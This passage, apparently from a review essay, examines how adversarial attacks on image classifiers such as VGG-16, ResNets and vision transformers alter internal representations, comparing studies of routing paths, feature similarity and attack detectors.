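| Attacked cat | 3, 6, 2 | car wheel | 0.953 | 0, 0.47, 0 |
| Real car wheel | 0, 3, 1 | car wheel | 0.953 | 0, 0.89, 0 |

For the original cat, leaving all three gates at 1 gives a cross-entropy of 0.191 and a penalty of 0.150. The fitted gates raise the cross-entropy only to 0.192 and cut the penalty to 0.034. The background gate closes because its channel has no effect on the output, and the spokes gate closes because its channel lowers the probability of "tabby cat". With the spokes gate closed, the fur channel can preserve the prediction at 69% of its strength.

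Wang and colleagues compare paths by their correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if two lists of gates rise and fall together in exact proportion, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. In the example, the attacked cat's gates have a correlation of 1 with those of the real car wheel and −0.5 with those of the original cat.

The fur channel is still three quarters as active in the attacked image as in the original. The gates don't show this activity because the network can output "car wheel" without the fur channel. A routing path therefore shows the evidence for a prediction and tends to leave out the evidence against it.

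### The attack settings

Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 0.01 for both targeted and untargeted attacks. They clipped only to the valid pixel range, so a pixel value could change by up to 0.1.

They do not state the pixel scale. A change of 0.1 is about 25 of 255 levels if values run from 0 to 1, well above the usual limit of 16. Software for ImageNet networks often standardises pixel values first, dividing them by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and in those units 0.1 is only about 6 levels. The 0-to-255 scale is unlikely, since rounding would erase a change of a tenth of a level.

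The size of the change matters because an attack can keep strengthening the target class after the label has changed. A close resemblance to the target class after a change of 25 levels would not show that a change of 6 levels has the same effect.

### The three displayed cases

For each convolutional layer of VGG-16, Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly the attacked image's gates correlated with those of the original image and with those of each of 50 ordinary images from the class the network assigned to the attacked image. They plotted the results for three attacks.

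In the first attack, the source class was "tabby cat" and the target class was "car wheel". At higher layers, the attacked image's path became less like the original image's and more like those of car wheel images. The second attack was untargeted, and the resulting image was classified as "borzoi", a breed of dog. It showed a similar trend, so the pattern does not depend on the attacker choosing the class in advance.

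The third attack changed "tabby cat" to "tiger cat". The divergence was hard to see. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the two classes' paths.

Three images are weak support for a general claim about attacks, and the paper gives no averages of these correlations over a larger set. The plots also omit a baseline, the correlation between the unattacked cat and the same 50 car wheel images. Some channels may be open for almost every photograph, which would produce a positive correlation with any class, so only an increase over that baseline would show that the attack had moved the path towards "car wheel".

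It would also help to compare the routing paths of ordinary target-class images with one another. These paths probably differ a good deal, because they also reflect how a photograph is composed. When Wang and colleagues grouped images of the tench, a fish, by their paths, side views of the fish formed one group and anglers holding their catch formed another. The *Supplementary Material* for the same paper shows a similar split in "car wheel", between pictures that include the car's body and front views of a single wheel. An attacked cat image could therefore correlate only modestly with most of the 50 images and still resemble them about as much as they resemble one another.

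The evidence that classes have typical paths in the high layers is much broader. Wang and colleagues fitted gates for all 50,000 validation images and grouped the images by the gates of one layer at a time, without using the labels. The groups matched the ImageNet classes better at higher layers. This supports the idea that an attacked image could follow a class's typical path, but the test included no attacked images.

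### How the fit favours the target class

Some of the resemblance to the target class follows from how the method fits the gates. For an attacked image labelled "car wheel", the gates have to preserve a high probability for that class, so they must keep channels open in the last convolutional layers that lead the fully connected layers to predict it. Ordinary car wheel images need channels that have the same effect, so some overlap near the output is expected however the attack works.

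The fit does not fully determine the result, because different combinations of the last convolutional layer's 512 channels could produce the same label. An attack might reach "car wheel" through channels that real car wheels rarely use, and then the correlation would stay low. The loss also does not specify the layer at which the attacked path should leave the original one. The correlations in the middle layers are therefore more informative than those at the top, although the middle layers' gates also depend on the final output because the method fits all layers together.

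The same problem makes the divergence from the original image look larger, because the gates can close channels that still respond strongly to the cat, as in the three-channel example. Measuring activations directly would avoid this, because an activation doesn't depend on which class the network outputs.

### A detector built on routing paths

Wang and colleagues used the paths to detect attacked images. They trained classifiers to tell the gates of ordinary images from those of attacked ones, using 1, 5 or 10 training images per ImageNet class and one attacked version of each. The test set had one validation image per class and an attacked version of each. They chose the targets by randomly reordering the classes, so most targets had little in common with the source class.

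The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for gradient boosting, the best of the three types of classifier tested. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher attack score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 come from the supplementary material.

| Network | 1 image per class | 5 images per class | 10 images per class |
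|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.753 | 0.759 | 0.785 |
| VGG-16 | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.935 |

An earlier detector, which looked for inconsistent features, had an AUC of 0.847. In a larger test on VGG-16, Wang and colleagues trained on 50 images per class and tested on the whole validation set. A gradient boosting classifier reached an AUC of 0.922, and a random forest classifier reached 0.929.

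Among the three networks, the detector performed worst on AlexNet. AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, and its high-layer paths separate the classes less clearly than those of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Both facts are consistent with the detector relying on a mismatch between low layers, which still reflect the original image, and high layers, which reflect the target class.

The AUC scores do not confirm that idea, because the detector receives the gates of all layers at once and can use any difference between ordinary and attacked images, including traces of the noise in the first layers. Such traces would help it because the training and test images came from the same attack. Testing detectors on the gates of one layer at a time, or on images with random noise of the same size, would help separate these explanations.

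Wang and colleagues tested the detector only on targeted attacks. They reasoned that most untargeted attacks end in a class close to the source class, and that the paths of close classes are hard to tell apart. The AUC scores therefore cover only the easier case, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label might escape detection more often.

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) proposes a detector that also compares an image with class-typical values layer by layer, but uses the features themselves instead of gates. The detector is based on the expectation that an attacked image's features correlate more with the wrong class in the last layers.

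### Channels that were silent in the original network

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) question whether a small subnetwork with the same output as the full network must contain the parts that produced that output in the full network. Their main counterexample involves "dead" neurons, which output zero for the given image and so contribute nothing to the original prediction.

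Removing some neurons can activate another that was inactive in the full network. For example, a neuron might receive +2 from one source and −3 from another. The sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero. If the fit removes the second source, the sum becomes +2 and the neuron activates. Restoring the original output may then depend on this neuron, although it played no part in the full network's prediction.

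Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that removes only active neurons while preserving the network's output. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been dead in the full network.

Wang and colleagues' method did much better. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons were originally dead. Random starting values between 0 and 1 produced paths that differed more from the set of originally active neurons. This is probably because gates of 1 initially reproduce the full network exactly, so dead neurons stay dead until other gates have changed, while random gates alter the network from the first iteration. Khakzar and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues chose the value 1 without discussing its role.

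This criticism weakens the method more than the result. Khakzar and colleagues themselves conclude that paths fitted from a start of 1 still roughly contain the critical neurons, and they say this is why Wang and colleagues saw meaningful patterns. For a photograph of a bird, Khakzar's group generated images that strongly activate the top neuron of such a path, and found that the neuron responds to feathers. For most of the other pruning methods they tried, the top neuron had no visible connection with the photograph.

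Their solution is to select neurons by how much each contributes to the output. One version multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, which gives every dead neuron a score of zero. For an attacked image, however, the output is still the wrong class, so this selection would remove the dead neurons but not the built-in bias toward the target class.

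Khakzar and colleagues cite two other studies that found different sparse paths for ordinary and adversarial inputs. One of them introduced the "effective path" in 2019, a method that extracts paths by profiling the network and takes up to 500 times less computation. A simple linear model trained on these paths detected images from six attacks, including attacks absent from its training data, better than Wang and colleagues' detector did. The finding that attacks leave unusual paths therefore does not depend on control gates, but detecting an unusual path does not show that it resembles the target class.

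### Tests on more images

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) came closest to a replication in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which shares one author with the 2018 study. They attacked ResNet-101 with the momentum version of the iterative sign attack and looked for paths that first diverge from the original image and then merge with the new class. One of their datasets had 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared each misclassified image with its original and with 20 ordinary images of the class the network had assigned to it.

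At every layer, the researchers took the attacked path's distance to the original path and subtracted its distance to the path of an ordinary image from the new class. This difference grows as the attacked path leaves the original or approaches the new class. They counted a diverging and merging pattern only if the difference rose at each of the last eight layers and reached its maximum at the final layer.

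They then ranked the 20 images by how similar their paths were to the attacked image's path, and counted the patterns among the closest one, three or five images. The table shows their scores for the 100 classes, converted into shares of all comparisons.

| Images compared | Wang and colleagues' gates | Cao and colleagues' gates |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 1 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Closest 3 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
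| Closest 5 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

The strict pattern is therefore rare, even though the fit favours the new class and the comparison uses the most similar images. If the difference were equally likely to rise or fall at each layer, it would rise eight times in a row in 0.4% of cases. The rates in the table are higher than that, but too low for the pattern to be a general rule.

The resemblance may be more common than the low rates suggest, because a single small dip in eight layers fails the test even if the attacked path ends up much closer to the new class than to the original. Cao and colleagues do not report how often the final layer alone shows this resemblance. The attack was also apparently untargeted, since they chose the comparison images after seeing which wrong labels the network gave. Many of those labels were probably close to the source class, and Wang and colleagues expected little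 visible divergence between close classes.

Cao and colleagues blame part of the problem on randomness in the fit. Different channels can detect nearly the same feature, so the method may choose one for the attacked image and another for the ordinary one. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they found two almost equally good paths for the same picture of a deer, each with a different channel that detected the deer's head. Comparing such paths would exaggerate the difference between two images that the network processes in much the same way.

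To solve this, they fit the paths one after another and add a penalty for differing from the paths already fitted. This raised the share of patterns in every class for which they compared the five closest images. Some of the improvement may come from the penalty itself, because it pulls the paths together. But it does this for both the original image and the new class, so it does not favour merging alone.

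In a case study, an expert used the method to examine an attacked panda image that the network had labelled "guenon", a kind of monkey. The attacked image's path diverged from the original image's path and eventually merged with that of a guenon image. The expert traced the loss of "panda" to a channel that detects black-and-white boundaries, which no longer responded to the outline of an ear. Other channels detected something like an eye in the top right corner, and later layers detected a monkey's face there. This illustrates how an attack might both remove features of the source class and add features of the new one. But the expert had picked the panda from 1,000 attacked images, and the guenon image was the one out of ten with the path most similar to the attacked panda's.

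Fitting one set of gates per class is another way to reduce the influence of individual images. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, used 1,000 images of a class and as many from other classes for each fit. The subnetworks were more alike when the classes were closer in meaning, which agrees with the explanation for the "tiger cat" case. The study used the subnetworks only to detect attacks and to highlight important image regions. For the iterative sign attack on CIFAR-10, a detector using the subnetworks had an AUC of 0.992, slightly below the 0.996 for the same kind of detector using the full network. A natural next test would be to compare attacked images with the class subnetworks layer by layer.

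Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) report a result that seems to contradict the 2018 finding, though they used a different kind of path. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, they traced how each pixel spreads through VGG-16, without fitting any gates. They described each image by the share of its area that each channel accounts for, in all 13 convolutional and 5 pooling layers. They show one example in which one-step FGSM caused a deer image to be classified as an airplane, and its path gradually approached that of a real airplane image. But across 400 groups of CIFAR-10 images, the attacked images were further from an image of the new class than the originals were.

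The displayed example alone would have suggested the opposite of the result for the 400 groups, so it is risky to generalise from single cases. Lyu and colleagues' experiment differed from the 2018 one, though. They used a one-step attack and measured Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the values, whereas correlation compares only their pattern. They also combined all layers into one distance, so differences in other layers could hide a move towards the new class in the last few.

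## Other measurements of similarity inside the network

An attacked image can resemble its target class in several senses, and papers often don't distinguish between them. Its features may have moved away from those of the source class, moved closer to those of the target class, or become typical of ordinary target-class images. A change of label shows only that the features have crossed the classifier's boundary between two classes.

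A small example shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the last feature layer of a network has three entries. The first is the "tabby cat" logit, the second is the "car wheel" logit, and the third affects neither. Ordinary cat images average (8, 0, 0), ordinary car wheel images average (0, 8, 0), and most images lie within 3 of their class average. The original image is exactly at the cat average, which is 11.3 from the car wheel average. The network labels all three attacked versions in the table "car wheel".

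| Attacked image | Features | Distance from cat average | Distance from car wheel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 12 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| B | 8, 9, 0 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| C | 1, 7, 0 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

Image A is no longer among the cats, but it is further from the car wheels than the original image was. Image B is closer to the car wheels than the original but still well outside their normal range. Only image C is within that range.

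### Movement away from the source class

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used 50 images from each of eight classes (four road vehicles, two animals and two fruits) and targeted each of the other seven classes for every image. They used three gradient-based attacks, the iterative sign attack, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and produced 42,000 attacked images in total.

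They used cosine similarity to compare the activations of the attacked image with those of its original at four layers spread over the depth of each network. The cosine similarity of two feature vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths.

The similarity fell with depth, and faster towards the output. For the iterative sign attack and PGD, it dropped to about 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, typically changed the activations less. Mikriukov and colleagues report the same decline for all networks, attacks and pairs of classes, and plot a few examples, such as "garbage truck" attacked towards "banana".

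A similarity of 0.2 is low, but the study gives no baseline, such as the similarity between two ordinary photographs of garbage trucks. Different photographs activate different channels in different places, so two photographs of trucks might also score well below 1. The description of the experiment also doesn't state the budget, and a large one could lower the similarity more than is needed to change the label.

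*Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar decline with a different measure. For each layer of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the study linked every image in a batch to the images with the most similar features, then compared the links among ordinary images with those among attacked versions of the same images. The two sets of links became less alike with depth for untargeted FGSM, the iterative sign attack, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attacks succeeded on only 41% to 56% of the images, so the averages also include images whose label did not change.

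### Movement towards the target class

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, ran the largest test of whether attacked images approach the target class. They attacked each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images towards ten targets, chosen from the classes with the lowest predicted probabilities, which gave 500,000 attacked images. They used Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, rather than a sign attack. Over 10 to 20 steps, it lowered the target-class loss on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once while keeping the Euclidean size of the perturbation small.

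They took features from the last convolutional layer and defined two ratios of average Euclidean distances:

r₁ = (distance from the attacked image to source-class images) / (distance between source-class images)

r₂ = (distance from the attacked image to target-class images) / (distance between source-class and target-class images).

Unmodified images of the source class would average 1 on both ratios, which gives a baseline that the routing-path plots lack. If r₁ is above 1, the attacked image is further from the source class than members of that class are from one another. If r₂ is below 1, the attacked image is nearer to the target class than source-class images normally are.

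| Network | r₁ | r₂ | r₁/r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 1.76 |

On all three networks, attacked images had, on average, moved away from the source class and closer to the target class. The features come directly from the network, without fitted gates, so the routing-path method's bias towards the target class cannot explain this result.

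The two ratios have different denominators, so r₂ < r₁ does not prove that an attacked image is nearer to the target class than to the source class. That also depends on how far apart the classes are. Let B be the average distance between source-class and target-class images, and W the average distance between source-class images. The attacked image is nearer to the target class if r₂B < r₁W, or B/W < r₁/r₂. For VGG-16, this means the classes must be less than about 1.73 times as far apart as two images of the source class. Dong, Su and colleagues do not report B/W. Photographs of the same class differ a good deal, so B/W is probably below the limit for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The limit is lower for AlexNet, so this is less certain there.

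They also retrained the networks on attacked images, with an extra penalty for any difference between the features of an image and those of its attacked version. The average r₁ then fell to 0.98 or 0.99, and r₂ rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. These figures overstate how much retraining helped, because they were measured on the same stored images, which the attack had optimised against the old weights. New FGSM attacks that changed pixel values by at most 5 on the 0-to-255 scale still reduced the retrained networks' accuracy to between 4% and 10%.

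Single channels showed the same shift. For each channel, Dong, Su and colleagues collected the 1% of ordinary images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most strongly. One channel in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among the attacked images, it responded most strongly to pictures of various other objects, most of which the network labelled as birds, and it did not respond to attacked pictures of real birds. In general, the more a channel specialised in a few related classes, the better its top attacked images matched those classes by target label and the worse they matched by actual content. The analysis covers only the strongest responses, so it provides little information about how an average attacked image activates a channel.

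*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses network dissection to name the channels of ResNet-152. This method takes pictures in which people have labeled regions as "blue", "airplane", "beach" and so on, and checks which labeled regions overlap with the areas where a channel responds most strongly. A channel counts as a detector for a label if the overlap is more than 4% of the total area covered by the labeled region and the channel's strongest responses.

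One attack changed the network's label from "airliner" to "seashore". Detectors for blue responded to both versions of the image, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue. In the last convolutional block, the airplane detectors responded less to the attacked image than to the original, and the beach detectors responded more. An attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch" likewise weakened the response of the lamp detectors and strengthened that of the sofa detectors.

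These two pairs are the paper's main evidence that the attack suppresses source-class concepts and promotes target-class ones inside the network. A larger test, which used untargeted PGD, found that the channels that an attack changed most were more likely to detect a nameable concept than randomly chosen channels, but it measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. The paper describes the two pairs in terms of a target class but does not make clear whether the attacker chose that class in advance.

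Mikriukov and colleagues subtracted the original image's activations in a late layer from those of the attacked image, then split the differences for each attack into three main directions. Shifting the original's activations along just one of the stronger directions raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the source class, though more slowly than shifting them along the full difference.

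The directions depended mostly on the target. Attacks on ResNet-50 with "taxi" as the target gave 63 directions, three for each combination of source class and attack. Two groups of about 20 similar directions each stood out, and both included vehicles, animals and fruit as source classes. An attack that turns a zebra into a "taxi" thus changes the features in partly the same way as one that starts from an orange. This is good evidence that the attacks push features consistently towards the target label, but the study does not compare the directions with the features of real taxis. The attacks could be pushing features into a region that the network labels "taxi" but that photographs of taxis never reach. The analysis also discards every decrease in activation before finding the directions, so it misses what the attack removes.

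### The pathway study that found the opposite

In the 400 groups of images that Lyu and colleagues tested, the attacked images ended up further from the new class than the originals were, as with image A in the example. Their attack and their measure both limit what can be concluded from this result.

One-step FGSM cannot correct its direction, so it may disturb many features unrelated to the new label. The result therefore does not apply directly to iterative attacks.

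The measure compares 5,696 area shares per image, one for each channel. In the deep layers, only one or a few channels account for most of the image. Suppose one channel accounts for 90% of the area in one image, and a different channel that detects nearly the same thing accounts for 90% in another. These two channels alone put the images about 1.27 apart, although the network may treat them almost alike.

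The measure also separates ordinary classes only weakly. In a test on 60 unattacked images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them was 2.98, and the threshold for significance was 2.08. For the three kinds of distance in the attack experiment (original to attacked, original to target, and attacked to target), the corresponding ratio was 98.7. The attack apparently affects this measure much more clearly than a difference in class does. An image that moves a long way in directions unrelated to class will be further from nearly all other images, including those in the target class.

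Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give opposite results for such an image. Image A is further from the car wheel average than the original was, but its cosine similarity to that average has risen from 0 to 0.42. The finding by Lyu and colleagues is therefore compatible with a push towards the new class, as long as there is also a larger disturbance in other directions. It is still evidence against the general claim that an attacked image ends up closer to its new class on every measure.

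### Typical membership of the target class

A network can give an image a convincing imitation of another image's features. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, demonstrated this by dropping the label from the attack altogether. They started from a source image and chose a guide image, and then changed the source image until its features at some layer matched those of the guide. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes the problem as

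minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x_guide)‖² while every pixel value stays within δ of the source image,

where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x at the chosen layer.

The altered image looks like the source to a person, but its features closely resemble those of the guide, which can come from an unrelated class. Sabour and colleagues describe these features as "generic and consistent with the space of natural images" and regard their images as different in kind from earlier adversarial images, which were made only to produce a wrong label. An attack that targets only the label can succeed with a feature vector that no photograph of the target class would produce.

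A detector that looks for unusual features can test whether attacked images become typical members of the target class. If they do, the detector should do no better than chance at spotting them. Dong, Su and colleagues built such a detector. For each ImageNet class, they fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the training images' features in the last convolutional layer. They calculated how probable an image's features were under the curve for the class the network assigned to it.

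The AUC was 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues compared their routing-path detector with the VGG-16 figure. On VGG-16, an attacked image therefore looks less typical of its assigned class than a random ordinary image does about 85% of the time. Attacked images do move closer to the target class as measured by the same study's r₂, but most can still be told apart from ordinary images of that class.

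The test may understate how unusual the attacked images are, because the ordinary images included those that the network misclassified (31.8% of them for VGG-16). A misclassified photograph is also likely to be untypical of the class the network assigned to it, which makes it harder to tell from an attacked one. However, the targets were always among the least likely classes. An attack with a close target starts from features that already resemble the target class, so it might produce fewer unusual images.

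Chen and colleagues report another result that seems to be evidence against typical membership. In the deep layers of VGG-16, targeted attacks with the same target class resembled one another less than untargeted attacks did, even though the targeted images all received the same label. They suggest that an untargeted attack mainly weakens the features of the original object, while a targeted attack also adds features of the new class, which leaves a more varied mixture.

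This is hard to interpret because the measure shows which images in a batch are most similar to one another, not how close they are to the target class. If an attack moved every image into the middle of the target class, the remaining differences between them would be small and partly random, so two successful attacks could produce different patterns of links. Comparing each attacked image with ordinary target-class images would be a more direct test.

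### Measurements on vision transformers

All the measurements so far come from convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and updates a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. It also updates an extra list, called the CLS token, which collects information from all the patches and is usually the input to the final classification.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) measured the CLS token at each of the 12 layers of ViT-B, a standard model trained on ImageNet. They took five images from each of 100 classes and paired each image with a random one from a random target class. The attack, similar to the method of Sabour and colleagues, changed the first image in each pair until its final CLS token matched that of the second.

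In layers 0 to 2, the attacked image remained very similar to its original. It became gradually less similar in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, its similarity to the original dropped sharply, while its similarity to the target image rose. The high similarity to the target at the end is expected, because the attack optimises it directly. Where the rise occurs is more informative, because the attack sets no goal for the earlier layers and the similarity could have risen sooner.

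*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports a similar result for medical images altered to match a target image's features. The table gives the altered images' average cosine similarities to the original and to the target.

| Dataset | Images | To the original | To the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | retina photographs | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| RFMiD2020 | retina photographs | 0.37 | 0.77 |
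| bloodMNIST | blood cells | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| dermaMNIST | skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.87 |

Even these close copies differed from ordinary images in their response to random noise, which was much more likely to change their labels. The researchers used this difference to build a detector that classifies each image with and without noise and flags it if the two labels differ. An ordinary image of the target class keeps its label when its pixels change a little. The altered image has similar features only at one precise set of pixel values, so a full definition of typical membership would also have to cover images with slightly different pixel values.

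Both studies attack features directly. They show that a vision transformer can represent one image almost as if it were another, but they do not measure how close an attack on the label alone would bring the image's representation to the target class.

### Traces of the source class

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, compared AlexNet with the human brain. They started with 40 ordinary photographs, each from a different category, and made two more images from each. One was an attacked version that looked unchanged to people, but AlexNet assigned it to a wrong class with a probability above 0.99. The other looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet assigned it to the photograph's correct class with a probability of 0.99.

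For each layer and each type of image, they listed the difference between each pair of the 40 images. They then correlated the list for ordinary photographs with the list for each of the other two types. A high correlation means that the layer arranges the images in the same way. For example, if two dogs are close together and far from a car among the ordinary photographs, the same is true of their altered versions.

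The arrangement of the attacked images correlated with that of the originals better than chance in every layer, although the correlation fell with depth. The noise images began near chance and became more like the ordinary photographs from the third layer on. They matched the ordinary photographs better than the attacked images did only in the eighth layer, the output, where the labels had to agree. In the seventh layer the difference between the two types of image was no longer statistically significant, so the reversal may begin slightly before the output.

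Brain scans of three volunteers, including one co-author, showed no such reversal. In all five visual areas Zhang and colleagues examined, responses to attacked images were more similar to responses to ordinary photographs than responses to noise images were. They also trained 120 models to predict brain responses to ordinary photographs from AlexNet's activations. Of these, 113 also predicted responses to attacked images better than chance, but only nine did so for noise images. AlexNet's activations thus still contained information about what a person sees in an attacked photograph, even though the network's output was wrong.

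This method compares how images are arranged relative to one another and does not measure their distance to the target class. The results still limit how far the attacked images can have moved. Each attack pushed an image towards some other class, so if the images had moved all the way, their arrangement would have been scrambled well before the output.

Attacked images may stay unusually close to their source class in AlexNet. The network has only eight layers, and its r₁ of 1.07 means that attacked images barely left their source class in the last convolutional layer. r₁ was much higher for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and Mikriukov and colleagues found that similarity fell most steeply in the deeper networks. Results from AlexNet's middle layers may therefore not hold at the same relative depth in a ResNet.

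Deeper networks also retain traces of the source class, sometimes even at the output. In tests by Dong, Su and colleagues, ResNet-18 gave the correct label to only 0.02% of the attacked images, but the correct class was still among its five most probable classes for 20.35% of them. For VGG-16, the share was 10.72%. The targets had been among the least likely classes, so the attack sometimes made a very improbable class the most probable one without moving the correct class far down the ranking.

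One of their examples shows such a trace inside VGG-16. The attack had changed the label of a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, to "moving van". Dong, Su and colleagues found that some of the channels whose removal changed the prediction most respond to birds. This is compatible with their finding that bird channels do not respond to attacked birds, because that finding concerned only the images with the highest activations. A channel can respond to an image too weakly for that image to be among them and still affect the prediction.

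Islam and colleagues provide the most practical evidence, since they recovered correct labels from attacked images without retraining the network. They compared pairs of original and attacked images to identify neurons that were important for the attacked versions but not for the originals. After they multiplied the activations of those neurons by a small factor, such as 0.1, the vision transformer classified attacked images with 77.8% accuracy. If weakening some activations restores the correct label, the others must still carry enough information to identify the source class.

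None of these studies trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations for ordinary images and then used it to label the attacked ones. Such a test would show at which layer the evidence for the target class first outweighs the evidence for the source class. Distances and examples of single channels cannot show this.

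## Why the similarity to the target class arises

Some of the similarity between attacked images and their target class follows from the way a classifier turns features into labels. The argument has three premises:

1. The last layer scores each class by a linear function of the feature vector it receives.
2. The network gives the original image the source label and the attacked image the target label.
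3. The attack barely changes the features in the early layers.

If all three are true, the features must shift towards the target's side somewhere between the early layers and the last one. To see why, let h be the original image's last feature vector and h′ the attacked image's. The logit of class c is w_c · h + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant. The source class s beats the target t on the original image and loses to it on the attacked one, so

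(w_t − w_s) · h + (b_t − b_s) < 0 and (w_t − w_s) · h′ + (b_t − b_s) > 0.

Subtracting one from the other gives (w_t − w_s) · (h′ − h) > 0, so the change in the features has a positive component in the direction w_t − w_s.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is exactly true of VGG-16, the ResNets and standard vision transformers, but it concerns only the feature vector just before the logits. In VGG-16, two nonlinear fully connected layers separate that vector from the last convolutional layer, where the routing paths end, so the argument does not apply directly to the convolutional channels.

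The second premise is true of every successful targeted attack on a correctly classified image. It is false for unsuccessful attacks, so averages that include them may understate the shift.

The third premise is the weakest. In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) attacked images of handwritten digits with FGSM at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. They then labelled each image by its nearest neighbours among ordinary images, using the features of one VGG-16 layer at a time. The table gives the share labelled correctly.

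| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Attacked | 69.2% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 23.3% |

By layer 4, the attack had already caused a drop of about 26 percentage points. But a budget of 0.3 is about 77 levels out of 255, nearly five times the usual limit on ImageNet.

A smaller budget disrupts the early layers less. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255. The networks misclassified every attacked image, but assigning each image to the class with the nearest average in an early layer still classified about 40% of them correctly. In those layers, attacked images also clustered by their true class as tightly as the originals did. The third premise is thus a fair approximation for small budgets. It matters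 only for locating the shift, since the first two premises are enough to show that the last feature vector has shifted.

### What the argument leaves open

An attack can shift an image's features towards the target class and still leave them far from it. Suppose the last feature vector has two entries, one for each class, and each entry is that class's logit. Target-class images average (10, 0) and source-class images average (0, 10). An attack that mostly removes the evidence for the source class might leave an image with features (1, 0.5), which gets the target label because 1 is greater than 0.5. This image is 9.01 from the target mean and 9.55 from the source mean, so it is far from both and only slightly nearer to the target.

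By cosine similarity, however, (1, 0.5) looks like a good match for the target mean, with a value of 0.89.

Real networks leave the features much more freedom to vary than this example does. VGG-16's last layer turns 4,096 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any logit, and therefore without affecting the label. If attacked images resemble the target class more closely than the label requires, the cause must be the attack, the data or the way the network represents classes.

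### Stepping past the boundary

One reason may be that the attack runs for a fixed number of steps, so it keeps strengthening the target class after the predicted label has changed. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) distinguishes attacks that try to find the smallest successful perturbation from attacks that push the loss as far as the budget allows. The iterative sign attack is of the second kind.

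In the two-entry example, suppose each step raises the target entry by 1 and lowers the source entry by 1 until the source entry reaches 0.

| Steps | Features | Target's lead | Distance from target mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | −10 | 14.1 |
| 6 | (6, 4) | 2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | (16, 0) | 16 | 6.0 |

An attack that stops when the label first changes ends after six steps, well short of the target mean. Four more steps reach the mean, and further steps go past it.

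The evidence is consistent with this explanation but indirect. Mikriukov and colleagues found that the iterative sign attack and PGD brought the target's probability close to 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the features less and produced a lower target probability. Extending that feature change beyond its original length raised the probability further. But Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses a different loss and measure of perturbation size, so the stopping point may not explain the whole difference.

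In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) varied the budget of a targeted PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 network. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starts and measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the source and target classes, so a score of 1 means that the attack changed the output by as much as the two classes typically differ.

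| Budget | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
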